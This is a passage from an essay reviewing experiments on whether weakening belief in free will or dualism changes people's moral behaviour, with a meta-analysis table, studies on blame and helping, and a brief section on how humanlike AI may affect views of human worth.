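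Schooler later co-wrote the most comprehensive review of this research, *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022). It combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The table gives their average effects in standard deviations. The last column adjusts for the tendency of small studies to reach reviewers only when their results are striking.

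| What the experimenters measured | Experiments | Average effect of messages against free will | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | +0.17 | +0.06 to +0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes | 23 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | +0.39 | 0 |
| Punishing wrongdoers | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

The messages changed what people said they believed, but there is no good evidence that they changed how people behaved. Even before the correction, the results for cheating and punishment were compatible with no effect. The corrections for these two are unreliable because they rest on few experiments.

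The review doesn't prove that giving up belief in free will is harmless, because the messages shifted beliefs only slightly, and the shift in belief about free will had shrunk by the end of a session. Someone who has thought for twenty years that nobody chooses anything might be affected in ways that someone who reads two pages of Crick for a psychology experiment is not.

These experiments are also hard to use as evidence about materialism, because the messages mostly attacked free will. A compatibilist could accept everything Crick wrote about neurons and still believe in free will. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues found that the messages weakened belief in dualism about as much as belief in free will. If participants had cheated more, it would have been hard to know which change was responsible.

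### Less blame, and sometimes less sympathy

Some of the effects psychologists looked for would be welcome. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that participants who had encountered arguments against free will, or read about brain research, favoured less retributive punishment. The researchers suggested that wider exposure to such ideas might make judges and jurors less punitive. Pereboom and Caruso would count this as progress, since they think nobody deserves suffering for its own sake.

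The evidence for this benefit is no better than the evidence for the harm. The punishment row of the table includes Shariff's experiments, and the average effect there is small and uncertain. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues also mention a study of professional judges in which reading a text against free will changed the judges' beliefs about it but not their judgments. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the cheating results as a product of small samples while still citing the results about mercy.

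Research on people's existing beliefs agrees more consistently with Shariff. People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour harsher retribution and are readier to blame victims for their bad luck. But they also tend to be more religious and conservative, so their belief in free will may not be what makes them punitive.

Biological explanations of mental illness seem to have mixed effects on attitudes toward patients. Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn found that American clinicians who read descriptions of patients reported less empathy when the symptoms were explained biologically rather than psychosocially. Haslam and two colleagues reviewed similar experiments and found that biological explanations led people to blame patients less but to be more pessimistic about their recovery.

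This may not be evidence that materialism makes people cold. *The illusion of the mind–body divide is attenuated in males* cites research suggesting that dualism promotes stigma against psychiatric patients, and both findings may have the same explanation. To a dualist, "it's his brain" may sound as if a broken organ has replaced the person. A consistent materialist thinks that the patient's sense of humour is also in his brain, so she has no reason to hear the diagnosis that way. Comparing two explanations of an illness would not test this properly unless researchers also asked the clinicians what they believed about healthy minds.

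### Helping Katie Banks

Asking people what they already believe is one way to avoid the weakness of brief prompts. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* (Genschow, 2023) reports five studies that did this, with 1,467 participants. In one, participants said how many hours they would spend helping an imagined neighbour, a student who had to look after her siblings after their parents died in a car crash. Others asked about different situations, or about help participants had given in the past.

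Across the five studies, belief in dualism correlated with helping at 0.26, compared with 0.14 for belief in free will. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they don't tend to do so at all.) A critic of materialism might reasonably cite this result, since it directly concerns belief in souls and measures beliefs people already held.

The connection is weak, though. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in belief account for about 7 percent of the differences in helping. The last study also raised that figure considerably, with a correlation of 0.58, while the other four ranged from 0.04 to 0.26. In that last study, people who believed strongly in determinism reported even more helping than the dualists did. One possible reason is that some participants chose high numbers whatever the question was.

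All five studies relied on self-reports, and none can show that belief in a soul causes kindness. Genschow notes that kindness might instead lead people to believe in a soul. He also suggests that dualists may help others because they think it is good for their own immortal souls. If so, their helpfulness doesn't clearly show that they are more convinced that Katie Banks matters for her own sake.

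### Machines that seem human

People who have never read philosophy may also change their view of human beings because machines have become more like them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) worries about the habit of calling AI systems "superhuman". She thinks it reduces a human being to a problem solver, and that people who accept this will value their own agency less. AI systems have become far more capable since she wrote, but her objection doesn't depend on their being bad at anything. Even if a machine that felt nothing outperformed people at every task, it would be a mistake to conclude that feeling doesn't matter.

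Her essay offers no experiments, and psychologists' experiments have had mixed results. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when machines seemed to have social and emotional abilities, people could come to see other humans as less human and accept worse treatment of employees. Perhaps people see humans as more distinct from machines when they think about what machines lack, and less distinct when they notice what machines share with us. We can't tell from either result how years of living with such machines will affect people.

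### Whether to keep quiet

Even if better studies showed that believing in materialism makes people crueller, materialism could still be true. Vohs and Schooler made a similar point when they allowed that free will might be a useful illusion. They added that if determinist messages encourage unethical behaviour, finding ways to protect the public from this danger "becomes imperative".

The physicist Paul Davies has suggested that free will may be "a fiction worth maintaining". Dennett noted that Davies apparently didn't think the truth had ruined his own morals, only that it might ruin other people's. In his essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, Dennett admitted that a "holy lie" about the soul would be tempting if respect for life were collapsing. But he thought it would fail, because too many people now know too much to believe it, and defending human worth with an unbelievable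 story makes that worth seem unbelievable too.

Dennett wanted values that people could still hold after learning where those values came from. One example he gave was the minimum age for driving. Nothing special happens in the brain on a sixteenth birthday, and some fourteen-year-olds would be safer drivers than some adults. People know this and keep the rule because a fixed line is useful and constantly arguing about it would waste time. Dennett thought people could settle the boundaries of human life in a similar way.

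The comparison supports drawing a line by convention better than it explains what the line protects. As Dennett says, fifteen-year-olds put up with the rule partly because they will soon be sixteen. A being on the wrong side of a line that protects life may never cross it, so it would be wrong to stop discussing whether the line is in the right place. That discussion requires some idea of what the protected beings are owed and why, which a convention can't supply.
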